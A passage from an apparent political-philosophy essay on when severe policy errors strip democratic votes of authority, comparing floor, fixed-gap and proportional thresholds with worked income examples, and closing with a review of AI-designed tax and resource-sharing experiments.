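Factory farms hold billions of animals each year. Nine out of ten pregnant sows in America live in crates where they can hardly move, and Halstead cites an estimate that about three million chickens a year are still conscious when they enter tanks of scalding water. He does not claim that animals matter as much as people. A ban would mainly make meat more expensive, and he thinks no reasonable theory would let a state permit the mass torture of dogs to keep prices down. This is a strong argument that factory farming is gravely wrong. It is less clear that it limits democratic authority, since theorists usually set the limit at people's basic rights or their equality as citizens.

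The case for more foreign aid depends on how bad it is to fail to help. Rich countries have given about $2.3 trillion. Halstead says that even if this aid had only eradicated smallpox, it would have saved lives for $46,000 each. Most voters in rich democracies nevertheless want to cut aid, perhaps because they overestimate how much is spent on it. In one poll, 26 percent of Britons thought it was among the top two or three items of government spending, when it made up 1.1 percent. Halstead is right that many theories recognise a duty to help very poor people abroad. But many people think that failing to save a stranger is less wrong than harming her, so they could accept the duty without considering every shortfall a severe injustice.

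Immigration controls are the case closest to lost prosperity, because Halstead cites economists who think open borders would double world output. This is a forecast about an enormous change, and forgoing a large gain is not necessarily unjust. On his argument, the injustice lies in using force to keep people from that gain. Some philosophers reply that states may do this to preserve their culture or fulfil duties to their own citizens, and David Miller denies that the controls are coercive. Halstead answers that duties to citizens could justify today's controls only if the welfare of foreigners counted for almost nothing. He may be right, but his argument that the injustice is severe depends on questions that voters disagree about.

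Many of the victims in these cases, such as foreign civilians, would-be migrants, future generations and animals, cannot vote in the countries whose policies harm them.

Halstead's cases show that severe injustice also occurs in democracies that are not failing, but not that it occurs in most areas of policy. He chose the cases for their severity, and some of his further examples, such as bans on genetically modified food and on paying kidney donors, are more contested. Each area of policy also contains thousands of decisions. An outrageous sentence for selling ecstasy may be a reason to take sentencing away from voters, but it is no reason to take away their control over treatment clinics.

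Halstead tests whether voters are responsible for an injustice by asking whether a change in majority opinion would end it. In most of his cases it probably would. This shows that voters could stop the injustice, but he needs to show that every available democratic procedure would continue it. What people want depends partly on what they know. Brennan cites the political scientist Scott Althaus, who estimated what Americans would want if they were fully informed about politics and found systematically different preferences. If Britons learned how little their government spends on aid, fewer of them might want to cut it, and a procedure that informed them before they voted would still be democratic.

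Some procedures give the public partial control. In an undated forum post, *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy*, Halstead argues that large private donations may be undemocratic but are unobjectionable if they prevent high stakes errors. A commenter suggests a fund that must by law support a cause such as global health, with voters controlling it within that limit. If both this fund and a billionaire's foundation would avoid high stakes errors, high stakes instrumentalism favors neither, but anyone who values an equal say has a reason to prefer the fund.

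### Experts and bosses

Direct replies to Halstead seem rare, but earlier work on democracy contains several objections to his argument. One is that a vote can lose its authority without anyone else acquiring it. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone has a right to rule because she knows what should be done. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government's authority, and superior knowledge does not substitute for their consent.

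Estlund holds that any justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. An objection may count even if it is mistaken, but the objections of racists who want to rule other races do not. Estlund says that even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, it would not follow that others could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, inland voters might reasonably doubt the engineers, and those doubts could count against the engineers' right to rule even if the engineers were correct about the wall.

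On Estlund's view, democracy has authority because it does better than a coin toss and is the most reliable procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. Even its unjust decisions can bind people. An unfair tax, for instance, may bind the people who pay it if it leaves them enough for a decent life. Estlund thinks there must be a limit to how unjust a binding decision can be, but he does not try to locate it.

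Halstead classifies Estlund as a pure instrumentalist, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Estlund grants that giving the right issues to the right experts would lead to "more justice and prosperity", but he says the trick is to know which experts to rely on and to justify that choice publicly. A pure instrumentalist would care about public justification only if it affected the results. Estlund could therefore accept much of Halstead's second premise and still resist the conclusion.

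Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, so he does not need to show that experts should be. But when an exam removes half the electorate, the other half makes laws for everyone, including the people who failed. Showing that one group should not rule does not show that another group has the right to. Brennan recognises that his principle leaves open whether there should be bosses at all, and he relies on the claim that restricted suffrage is less unjust than the alternative. If a country must choose between the two, that is a reason to choose restricted suffrage, but it does not obviously give someone who failed the exam a reason to obey.

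How much Estlund's objection matters depends on what the experts need to do. If a storm surge will arrive tomorrow, the engineers can pile sandbags on public land without giving anyone orders, much as a passer-by may pull a child out of a river. To build a permanent wall, they must tax inland households and take land on the coast. The people affected then need a reason to comply, and they don't get one just because the vote no longer binds them. A duty to protect one another from drowning might give them a reason, like the duty to rescue in Arneson's case of the sinking boat. Such a duty is much harder to find when the wall would only make each household $200 a year better off.

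### Evidence for the replacement

Christiano would give up democracy only on good evidence that its replacement would do much better, and he thinks the evidence mostly points the other way. He cites research suggesting that democracies with high participation and real competition protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies. To explain this, he argues that politicians in a democracy have to win over people with different views, which tends to prevent the worst abuses. He also doubts that, if a majority might violate a minority's rights, giving power to an even smaller group would be a reliable remedy.

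This is good evidence against replacing democracy with dictatorship, but Halstead's example is a board of experts that controls drug policy in a country that otherwise remains democratic. Such a board would resemble a constitutional court more than an authoritarian government. Halstead asks why judges may protect freedom of religion if experts may not prevent unjust drug laws. Christiano could answer that courts work from a short public list of rights, so people can check whether a court has exceeded its role, whereas a drug board would have to balance pleasure, addiction, crime and policing costs. That difference is a reason to examine the board carefully, but it doesn't justify assuming that the board would do worse.

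The evidence for such a board would have to apply to one that a country could actually have. To illustrate popular hostility to the science, Halstead mentions David Nutt, a scientist who lost his post on the British government's advisory council on drugs because of popular pressure after he publicised evidence about the relative harms of different drugs. The episode also suggests that voters who dislike an expert body's advice may put pressure on its members or on the politicians who appoint them. Insulating the board further would reduce this pressure, but would also make it harder to remove experts who were corrupt or wrong.

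Prompted by events such as Brexit and the Colombian vote against peace with the FARC guerrillas, Mulligan proposes in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* to extend the vote as widely as possible but give more weight to the votes of more competent citizens. He argues that this would probably lead to better outcomes than democracy. Even if he is right, this does not establish Halstead's second premise, because a country could make better decisions on average and still imprison people unjustly or start disastrous wars. The premise is true only if there are procedures that avoid such errors in most areas of policy and in every existing democracy.

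Halstead is right that nobody can assume that democracy produces the best results. But if an equal say has intrinsic value, taking it away from voters who already have it is a loss in itself, so uncertainty about results favors keeping it. If nobody knows whether a board would prevent severe injustice, high stakes instrumentalism does not yet require anyone to create one. It does give people a reason to investigate, perhaps through small trials of the kind Brennan suggests.

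### Who may judge that the threshold has been crossed

People disagree about how bad an outcome is, as well as about policy. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) imagines a society with a working legislature and courts, whose members sincerely care about rights but still disagree about abortion, affirmative action and religious toleration. Waldron thinks such disagreements concern the core of each right as well as the edges. Two people can both value free speech, agree that racist hate speech raises a central question about it, and disagree about whether to restrict such speech. There may be a correct answer, but people can reasonably deny it. The society needs to settle the question so that people can act together. Giving it to a court does not remove the disagreement, because judges disagree about rights too and usually decide by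 majority vote.

The same problem affects a threshold of severe injustice. Most supporters of immigration controls think the controls are just, not that popular support excuses a grave injustice. If voters lose authority over any policy that is severely unjust, the dispute about immigration becomes a dispute about whether the threshold applies, and whoever settles it effectively decides immigration policy.

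Halstead tries to limit the disagreement by appealing only to what reasonable moral theories have in common. He calls a theory reasonable if it avoids obvious and gross moral mistakes and can withstand some criticism. He doubts that a theory which denies animals any rights against mistreatment would qualify. But people who disagree about a policy will also disagree about which mistakes are gross. Even if philosophers agreed, their agreement would be evidence about justice but would not justify overruling everyone else.

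In the discussion below Halstead's forum post, a commenter asks how large an error must be for democratic authority to lapse, and says that his own guesses range over several orders of magnitude. Halstead replies that the boundary is "defined fuzzily and arbitrarily" and that he thinks it impossible to do better in a theoretically satisfying way. A boundary this vague gives a great deal of power to whoever applies it. If any threshold T between $500 and $50,000 per household is defensible, an official can uphold or cancel a referendum that costs each household $6,000 by setting T above or below that amount.

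Christiano has objected to Waldron that people also disagree about procedures, so a society that needs a procedure to settle every disagreement would need another to choose the first, and so on without end. Waldron replies in *Disagreement and Response* (2006) that a society has to choose some way of deciding, even if people disagree about which one. Their disagreement is no reason to skip that choice and impose one side's view of the original question. This is a good answer, but it does not show that a majority should decide whether the majority has gone too far. Voters would then be judges in their own case, as the engineers would be if they decided when to overrule a referendum.

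It would be better if a court or panel with nothing to gain from the wall, rather than the engineers, decided whether L exceeds T. The engineers could then act only if the panel found that L was greater. The panel would still make mistakes, so it should have to meet the reliability test Christiano sets for courts. In an emergency, the engineers might have to act first and justify themselves to the panel later.

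According to Halstead's post, Waldron came to accept high stakes instrumentalism. If he did, he could still consistently ask who is entitled to apply it. His case against judicial review always applied only to societies with working institutions and a commitment to rights. He has argued that his native New Zealand is in danger of failing these conditions because its parliament legislates too peremptorily.

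### Disobeying, blocking and replacing

If a vote loses its authority, people might disobey the decision, officials might block it, or the country might replace the procedure that produced it. Each response needs its own justification.

Disobedience needs the least justification, because a person who no longer has a duty to obey a decision can ignore it without claiming power over anyone. If a referendum forbade villagers to build embankments on their own land, and a surge was on its way, they could build them without taking over flood policy. Waldron recognises limits of this personal kind. People accept common procedures because they would rather act together than follow their own convictions alone, but this preference may not hold on every issue. The American abolitionist John Brown may have been willing to cooperate with his fellow citizens on many issues, but he would rather act alone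 than accept a settlement that allowed slavery. His refusal to comply did not give him authority over other opponents of slavery who did comply.

Blocking a decision affects everyone, so it requires an official with the right to act and some evidence that such officials act reliably. It also works only against certain injustices, such as a thirty-year drug sentence or a border law, which a court can strike down. A court cannot cut emissions, pay for vaccines or build a sea wall by declaring that voters were wrong to refuse. About half of Halstead's cases are largely failures to act, and to correct them someone must raise money, write rules and enforce them. Estlund's question about what makes the expert a boss is therefore much harder to avoid in these cases than when a court cancels a law.

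Replacing a procedure requires comparing it with the alternative over many decisions, because a board that would have handled last year's referendum better might handle the next twenty worse. Halstead's principle avoids this problem in theory, because it applies to one decision or set of decisions at a time and depends on what each procedure would actually produce. In practice, a country has to decide who will be in charge before it knows the results. It could transfer only the decisions that voters seem likely to get badly wrong, but someone would have to predict which those are. A single terrible vote, even one that officials may block, falls far short of what Christiano thinks would defeat an assembly's authority altogether.

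Whether a decision regains its authority after the danger or harm ends depends on why the authority lapsed. If a law lost its authority by denying some citizens their rights, repealing it removes the problem. If the danger of a storm surge outweighed a vote against building a wall, the vote's original basis remains, so its authority should return once the danger has passed. Engineers who had put up temporary barriers would then have to remove them if the voters still objected. If the engineers had built a permanent wall, the voters would instead regain control over whether to maintain it.

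High stakes instrumentalism does not itself require officials to return a decision to voters. Once voters would no longer commit a severe injustice, the principle favors neither them nor the experts. The reason to return control must come from the value of an equal say. A pure instrumentalist would return it only if doing so produced better results.

It is hardest to tell whether voters should regain control when a board has replaced them for several years. Suppose drug sentences have become fair under the board. This may be only because voters no longer set them, and voters cannot easily show that they would do better now if they never get to decide. The board could remain in power indefinitely because of a previous generation's mistakes. To prevent this, a country could set an expiry date for the board's powers and return some decisions to voters early, so that people could see whether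 the old injustices came back.

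## Whether the threshold should be absolute or relative

A panel deciding whether a vote still binds would first need to know what to measure. Most of the examples so far have set the threshold at a sum of money, such as $5,000 per household. A defender of thresholds could instead choose a percentage of income, or a minimum income that no vote may leave people below. The choice can determine whether a particular vote keeps its authority.

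Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, explains the difference between absolute and relative thresholds with poverty lines. An absolute line does not depend on what other people have, so someone who eats too little to stay alive is below it however much her neighbours eat. A relative line, such as a share of the median income, does depend on what others have. A relative threshold for democratic authority depends instead on what the best feasible alternative would have produced.

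### Three tests applied to four countries

Write V(A) for the value of the best feasible alternative. The threshold can then be a floor F, a fixed gap T (as in the schema "D binds unless L > T") or a proportional gap p:

- Floor: D binds unless V(D) < F.
- Fixed gap: D binds unless V(A) − V(D) > T.
- Proportional gap: D binds unless (V(A) − V(D)) / V(A) > p.

The floor and the fixed gap are absolute thresholds, and the proportional gap is a relative one. Suppose the floor is $15,000 a year per person, the fixed gap is $10,000, and the proportional gap is 25 percent of average income under the alternative. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone in a country earns the same amount.

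| Country | Income under democracy | Income under the best feasible alternative | Gap | Gap as a share of the alternative | Tests on which the vote stops binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $12,000 | $13,000 | $1,000 | 7.7% | Floor |
| Middle-income | $40,000 | $44,000 | $4,000 | 9.1% | None |
| Rich | $80,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | 33.3% | Fixed gap, proportional gap |
| Very rich | $400,000 | $440,000 | $40,000 | 9.1% | Fixed gap |

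The two absolute tests disagree about three of the four countries, so calling a threshold absolute is not very informative unless one says which kind it is. The tests can agree, since a country with an income of $12,000 that could have had $30,000 would fail all three.

The floor is by far the easiest to apply, because a panel only has to find out what people earn. For either of the gaps, it also has to estimate what they would have earned if someone else had decided. The proportional gap also requires choosing which income to measure the gap against, since the rich country's $40,000 gap is a third of what it could have had but half of what it has. If the limit is 25 percent of the alternative, the vote binds until the alternative is more than a third better than the democratic result.

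### Additive and multiplicative thresholds

The fixed gap and the proportional gap have counterparts in moral philosophy. The legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, wanted to build moral constraints into the cost-benefit models that economists use. They proposed to decide whether someone may breach a constraint with a mathematical threshold function, which specifies how much must be at stake. Such a function can be additive or multiplicative. If H is the harm that an act does and B is the harm it prevents, the act is permissible when:

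B − H > K (additive), or

B / H > m (multiplicative).

If K is fifty lives, it is permissible to kill one person to save 52, but also to kill 1,000 people to save 1,051, which hardly anyone would accept. If m is 50 instead, killing 1,000 people is permissible only when it saves more than 50,000. The multiplicative function, which has the same form as the simple sliding scale for wrongs of different seriousness, seems better here because each additional victim raises how much good the act must do.

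But a constant ratio also has problems. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, imagines someone who thinks it right to kill ten innocent people only if this would save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid killing 10 million people with an atomic bomb to save the entire human race of 7 billion, because that is only 700 to 1. Wonnell thinks the two decisions are morally separate and that no linear rule fits both.

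A threshold set as a percentage of income can go wrong in a similar way, because a limit that looks sensible for incomes of $40,000 can allow terrible harm to people near subsistence. Suppose a vote in a very poor country leaves people with $600 a year, when the alternative would have given them $780. The gap is 23 percent, so the vote binds on the proportional test, even though the missing $180 might be the difference between hunger and enough food.

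The fixed gap corresponds to the additive function and the proportional gap to the multiplicative one, but the second match is superficial. In the killing cases, H measures what the act does to its victims, so the wrong grows with H. The proportional test uses national income instead, and overruling a vote is not obviously a greater wrong in a richer country. Overruling a voter in the very rich country does not take ten times as much say from her just because she has ten times the income of a voter in the middle-income country.

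The account of rights in Brink's *Two Conceptions of Rights* (2023) seems to favour an absolute threshold. Brink calls a right contributory if it is an important reason that usually settles what to do but that other reasons can defeat. He compares such rights to the duties W. D. Ross described, which make the same contribution wherever they occur. If an equal say works like this, overruling a vote should require a benefit of the same size everywhere, though not necessarily the same number of dollars.

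### The diminishing value of income

An extra $1,000 usually does much more for a poor person than for a rich one. The standard way to represent this is to treat welfare as a curve that rises with income but flattens out. If welfare is the natural logarithm of income, the loss from a democratic decision is:

ln V(A) − ln V(D) = ln (V(A) / V(D))

If welfare is logarithmic in income, the loss of welfare depends only on the ratio between a country's actual income and the income it could have had. The middle-income country and the very rich country both lose 9.1 percent of what they could have had, so they lose the same amount of welfare. A threshold set at a fixed loss of welfare is therefore also set at a fixed percentage loss of income. The 25 percent limit corresponds to a welfare loss of ln (4/3), or about 0.29.

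The curve could also be steeper, in the sense that extra income loses its value faster. For example, welfare might equal −1,000,000 divided by income, where the million only serves to avoid tiny numbers. This measure approaches zero as income grows without limit. The losses for the four countries are then as follows (the units of the two columns are not comparable with each other):

| Country | Loss of welfare on the logarithmic curve | Loss of welfare on the steeper curve |
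|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.08 | 6.41 |
| Middle-income | 0.10 | 2.27 |
| Rich | 0.41 | 4.17 |
| Very rich | 0.10 | 0.23 |

On the steeper curve, people in the very rich country lose only a tenth as much welfare from a 9.1 percent gap as people in the middle-income country do. People in the poor country lose the most, even though their gap is the smallest in both dollars and percentages.

The three tests therefore differ partly in how they value income. If every dollar matters equally, a fixed amount of welfare corresponds to a fixed gap in income. If welfare is logarithmic, it corresponds to a proportional gap. If the curve is steeper, the result is more like a floor. With a threshold of 5 units on the steeper curve, only the poor country's vote loses its authority out of the four, as with a floor of $15,000. Someone with $200,000 is within 5 units of the highest possible welfare, so in a country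 where everyone earns that much, no vote could lose its authority because of lost income, however good the alternative was.

Surveys or people's behaviour might reveal how quickly income loses its value, which would make this choice less arbitrary, but the shape of the curve does not determine how much welfare an equal say is worth. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) also warns against confusing two reasons for giving extra weight to poor people's gains: money does more for their welfare, and the distribution of welfare matters too. Someone who chooses a very steep curve because she thinks the poor deserve priority has made a moral judgement, which evidence about how much people enjoy their money cannot confirm.

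The one serious argument left for a fixed gap in dollars is that money that does little for the people who forgo it could do a great deal for someone else. $40,000 buys as many vaccines in the very rich country as in the rich one, so if either country would give its extra income away, it doesn't matter that the income is worth less to its own residents. But the argument depends on what the country would do with the money. If the people of the very rich country would spend it on luxuries for themselves, everyone else loses almost nothing when they forgo it.

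Without that argument, the fixed gap is hard to defend. Suppose that every country's votes cost it a tenth of the income it could have had. A country with an income of $45,000 then forgoes $5,000, while one with an income of $180,000 forgoes $20,000. If the threshold falls between those two amounts, voters in the richer country lose their authority because they are rich, even though they judged no worse than anyone else.

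### Having enough

The case for a floor draws on sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) takes the core of this view to be that benefits to people below some line have priority over benefits to people above it. Harry Frankfurt, whom Timmer discusses, thought that someone has enough money if he is content with what he has, or if it is reasonable for him to be. If people in the rich country have enough in this sense, it seems reasonable for them to turn down another $40,000 to keep control of their own affairs. A floor also resembles Christiano's economic minimum, although his minimum depends on what people need to exercise their rights.

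However, a floor that depends only on V(D) has an absurd consequence. In the poor country, the vote would lose its authority even if the alternative offered only $12,010 instead of $13,000. No vote on any subject could bind people there until their income reached $15,000, so poverty alone would deprive them of democratic authority. The test should at least require that the vote contributes to their being below the floor and that the alternative would substantially reduce the shortfall.

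What counts as substantial depends on what the floor is for. Timmer distinguishes headcount principles, on which as many people as possible should reach the line, from principles that also count how far people fall short. The poor country's alternative lifts nobody to $15,000, so a headcount principle gives the panel no reason to prefer it. But the alternative cuts each person's shortfall from $3,000 to $2,000, which is a considerable improvement if shortfalls matter. Headcounts make sense when anyone below the line will die, as when a hospital can perform only so many operations. Income is different, since $13,000 is better than $12,000 even if neither is enough. Most defenders of a floor for democratic authority should therefore care about shortfalls.

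They should also stop assuming that everyone earns the average. In a country with an average income of $40,000, a tenth of the people might live on $8,000, and a floor on the average would not help them. The panel should look at individual incomes, including what they would be under the alternative. If the engineers could raise the average from $80,000 to $120,000 only by flooding a valley and leaving its farmers with $5,000 each, the vote against their plan would keep those farmers from falling below the floor.

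Even with these repairs, a floor gives no weight to gains above it. Suppose that everyone in a country has $16,000 and could have $200,000. If the floor is $16,000 or lower, the vote binds. Frankfurt also said that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. This does little to defend the floor, because it concerns inequality, and it could still matter a great deal whether everyone had more. Sufficientarians can accept this. As Timmer explains, the priority they give to people below the line can be lexical, so that no benefit above it ever outweighs a benefit below, or weighted, so that large enough benefits above it sometimes do.

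Zamir and Medina use a lexical ranking in their own model, which, according to Wonnell, puts lives before money. Under this ranking, the sea-wall panel would first compare how many people would drown with and without the wall, and would consider household income only if the numbers were equal. That order is sensible when a storm surge is coming. Strictly applied, though, it would let one additional death outweigh any loss of income, and a country with more income can usually prevent more deaths. A panel that refused to trade lives for money could therefore end up with more deaths than one that was willing to.

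### When the alternative improves

A relative threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose the rich country's best alternative would once have produced an income of $100,000. The gap was 20 percent, so the vote was binding. Economists then find a better tax system, the alternative rises to $120,000, and the gap grows to 33 percent. Nobody has lost income or broken a promise, and the voters have not changed their minds. It is odd for them to lose their authority over taxation because of a discovery they had no part in.

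The fixed gap has this problem as well, because it also depends on V(A). Only the simple floor avoids it entirely.

A defender of a relative threshold can answer that duties often change when better options appear. Suppose an infection kills a thousand children a year in some country, and nobody can prevent it. A cheap vaccine then becomes available, but voters forbid the health ministry to distribute it. The same number of children die as before, but the ban is appalling because the vaccine could save them. It seems right that the ministry may ignore the ban, and if it may, the vote has lost its authority because the alternative improved.

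The example answers the general objection but not the version about income. The children's deaths were terrible all along, and the vaccine only gave someone the power to prevent them. An income of $80,000 is not terrible, and it does not become terrible when economists find a way to raise it to $120,000. People may have good reason to adopt the better tax system, but it is much harder to believe that officials may impose it if the people refuse.

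A gap test also creates bad incentives because its result depends on the alternative. An elected government that wanted to protect its authority could disband the engineers' commission so that nobody could do better. Its opponents would have a reason to exaggerate what they could achieve. A panel could handle the first case by counting an alternative as feasible if the government had destroyed it for this purpose. Exaggeration is harder to handle, because no one can check the income that a rejected policy would have produced.

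### Forgone gains and averted harms

The vaccine and tax system examples suggest that preventing harm counts for more than providing a gain. Threshold deontologists disagree about this, or at least emphasize it differently. Brink holds that a moderate constraint gives way when there is enough "good to be produced or harm to be avoided", and he does not rank the two. Zamir and Medina likewise allow people to override constraints when enough good or bad is at stake. According to Alexander, Moore holds that good consequences can override a constraint especially if they avert something horrible "as opposed to merely making people quite well off". The word "especially" suggests that on this view a forgone gain might still count, but for less.

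A panel could put this into numbers by multiplying forgone gains by some fraction g before adding them to the harm that the vote causes:

L = harm + g × forgone gain

Suppose g is a fifth and the fixed gap is still $10,000. If people in the rich country have $80,000 and vote against a policy that would give them $120,000, the $40,000 they forgo counts as only $8,000, and the vote binds. If they have $120,000 and vote for a policy that leaves them with $80,000, the full $40,000 counts as harm, and the vote does not bind. Many people would find this plausible, because a family that loses a third of its income may have to sell its home, whereas a family that never had the money has made no plans that depended on it.

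But that explanation only supports counting the disruption, which a good measure of outcomes would include anyway. It does not show that the remaining loss matters less when people never had the money. The distinction also depends heavily on when the panel assesses the outcome. Suppose the country closes its ports and income falls from $120,000 to $80,000. The vote to close them causes a harm. Ten years later, people have adjusted, and a vote to keep the ports closed only forgoes a gain, although it leaves them as poor as the first vote did, so voters would have more authority to continue a mistake the longer it had lasted.

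What a person goes without, and how badly she needs it, seem to matter more than whether she ever had it, so it is better to ask what the missing income would have done. "Merely making people quite well off" describes a bigger kitchen or a longer holiday, but a country that grows from $16,000 to $200,000 also gets hospitals, sound houses and clean water, which would prevent some deaths. Those deaths are harms, even though the income that would have prevented them is a forgone gain. Conversely, the sea wall averts flood damage, but if that damage amounts to $200 a year for a comfortable household, it is not a horror.

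The remaining gains only make comfortable people richer. An individual may turn down such gains. A nurse who refuses a job that pays 50 percent more, for example, wrongs nobody. Deontologists call this permission to do less than the best an "option". If a country had a similar option, forgone luxury would never count against the authority of a vote.

In *Private and public morality*, a chapter of their book, Zamir and Medina argue that moral constraints apply to legislators and regulators as well as to private people. But they do not think that governments have options, meaning permissions to do less than the best, and Wonnell objects to combining these two views. The nurse's case does not settle the dispute, because she gives up only her own money, whereas a majority that rejects the better tax system also gives up the money of everyone who voted for it. Still, those voters had an equal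 say, and officials who imposed the system anyway would be acting for people who had just refused it. A country's permission to stay poorer than it might be is probably weaker than the nurse's, but it still exists.

Wonnell also asks whether a constraint should yield when everyone would expect to benefit from suspending it. If the better tax system would raise every resident's income by $40,000, officials might claim that people would have agreed in advance to be overruled in such cases. He worries about giving officials the power to breach constraints on the theory that people would have waived them earlier. The worry is greater after a referendum, because the vote is better evidence of what people agree to than a guess about what they would have said.

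### Combining the tests

An absolute threshold alone gives no weight to enormous gains, and a relative threshold alone can take decisions away from comfortable people because someone has found a way to make them richer. The obvious response is to use both, but the resulting view depends greatly on how they are combined.

If a vote loses its authority when it fails either the floor or the proportional test, the votes in both the poor country and the rich country stop binding. This rule takes account of enormous forgone gains, but the rich country's vote still lapses as soon as the alternative is good enough. If a vote loses its authority only when it fails both tests, every vote in the table binds. An improving alternative then can't by itself end the authority of a vote that leaves people comfortable, but a country with $16,000 that could have had $200,000 is still bound by its vote, as it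 was under the floor alone.

A more flexible version would make the permitted percentage loss depend on income, for example 5 percent below $15,000 and 25 percent above it. The votes in the poor country and the rich country would again stop binding, and a gain of $10 would no longer be enough to overrule anyone. But if the alternative would be 10 percent better, the vote would still bind people with $15,100 but not people with $14,900. The steeper welfare curve removes this jump. With a threshold of 4 units, a vote lapses if people could have had about $600 more at an income of $12,000, $7,600 more at $40,000, or $37,600 more at $80,000. Above $250,000, a vote never lapses over lost income.

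The curve gives attractive verdicts on all four countries, but officials can manipulate the choice of curve as well as the level of the threshold. An official who wants to overrule the rich country's voters can measure welfare by logarithms and set the threshold at 0.29, so that their vote lapses and the poor country's binds. An official with the opposite aim can reverse both verdicts by choosing the steeper curve and a threshold of 5 units. Each could cite respectable reasons. Wonnell thinks threshold views are easy to abuse in this way because people have so much freedom to decide where a constraint yields, and even which act it forbids. He points out that when speech harms someone, we can treat either the speech or the government's interference with it as the act that needs justifying. Similarly, the engineers could say that the voters breached a constraint by leaving the villages exposed,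 and the voters could say that the engineers breached one by ignoring them.

He also doubts that a mathematical function captures how people should experience following a moral rule. For officials, this is the problem of preemption. A floor makes the problem less serious, because officials don't have to think about incomes until there are signs that people are going without food, shelter or medical care.

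Combining the tests but giving them different consequences would be more promising. If a vote leaves people below the floor, and the alternative would substantially reduce their shortfall, officials may act. If everyone is above the floor and the proportional gap is more than 25 percent, officials may only publish their estimate and require a delay and a second vote, the remedy already suggested for losses just over T. People in the rich country would have to consider the $40,000 before refusing it again, but officials could never take the decision away from them, however much the alternative improved. The poor country's vote would lapse if the panel judged that an extra $1,000 was a substantial improvement.

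The weakness of this arrangement is that people in the rich country can refuse twice. Someone who thinks a large enough gain must eventually override any vote will say the second vote only postpones the problem. She could increase the gain until it included cures for diseases that still kill people in rich countries. But then, as with the vaccine, officials would have a reason to act that does not depend on how much richer everyone could have been. To account for that reason, the floor would have to cover avoidable deaths as well as income, and it would rise whenever medicine made another death avoidable.

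## What is known about the gap between democratic choices and AI-recommended policy

In the examples so far, the alternative to a vote has been a commission of engineers or a board of experts. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that recommended better policies than either would raise V(A), the value of the best feasible alternative. The gap could then exceed a threshold even if people voted as they did before. Whether it would depends on how good the system's recommendations are and how voters respond to them.

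### When AI advice leaves a gap

Suppose an AI system advises the coastal country to build the sea wall. The advice creates an outcome loss only if the wall would leave people better off, the country could build it, and the voters reject it. If the voters take the advice, L is zero, however good the advice was. A country that adopted every good AI proposal might therefore be much richer because of AI and still have no gap.

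Voters can also adopt only part of the advice. Suppose average income is $40,000, and a set of AI recommendations would raise it to $48,000. If voters reject all of them, the gap is $8,000, or 16.7 percent of the $48,000. If they adopt recommendations that account for three quarters of the gain, income rises to $46,000 and the gap is 4.2 percent. Testing how good the advice is therefore gives at most an upper limit on L.

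The advice must also be better by a standard that does not just assume the adviser's values. Voters who understand the forecast perfectly may still accept more flooding in their cellars in exchange for lower taxes, and they are not mistaken just because an AI system ranks the options differently.

### Simulated taxes

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Its inhabitants, who are also AI programs, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. They differ in building skill, and each learns by trial and error to get the most after-tax income for the least work. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the inhabitants in equal shares. The planner learns the same way, and its reward is a measure of social welfare.

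In a very simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner set almost the same taxes as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal under those conditions. In the more complex economy, its taxes did better than the formula's. With four inhabitants, they scored over 8 percent higher on the sum of everyone's utility, weighted toward people with low incomes, and over 12 percent higher on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten inhabitants, the improvements were about 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

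The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, the best builder bought less wood and stone when its tax rose, so the poorest inhabitants earned less even though their incomes were far below the affected bracket.

The 8 percent improvement is in a welfare score, not in income. If V is average income, the planner's taxes were worse than no taxes, because the untaxed economy was always the most productive. An earlier paper from the same project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47 percent more equality and 11 percent less productivity than in the untaxed economy. Whether the AI-designed taxes create a gap or close one depends on how much equality is worth, which is one of the things people vote about.

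The closest thing to a democratic choice in these simulations was a simplified copy of the US federal tax schedule. The planner beat it in nearly every comparison, but in one of the six scenarios its advantage on the product of equality and productivity was not statistically significant. The inhabitants never voted on any schedule, so the simulations include no case of voters rejecting the planner's advice. Zheng and colleagues describe the results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

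### An AI-designed rule that won votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked people to vote. They put players into online groups of four. Each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each, depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent and was then shared out according to a rule. The coins were worth real money at the end.

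The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people had contributed and voted in earlier games. They then trained an AI system to design a sharing rule that would win the simulated players' votes. Finally, new human players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 513 of 776 |
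| Each player gets back 1.6 times what she paid in | 450 of 740 |
| Shares depend on the fraction of her coins each player paid in | 951 of 1,744 |

The AI's rule also rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 47.4 percent of the votes in the most unequal groups against the rival that rewarded fractions without this penalty, a result not reliably different from a tie. Koster and colleagues then trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would share out the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3 percent preferred the AI's rule to the human referees.

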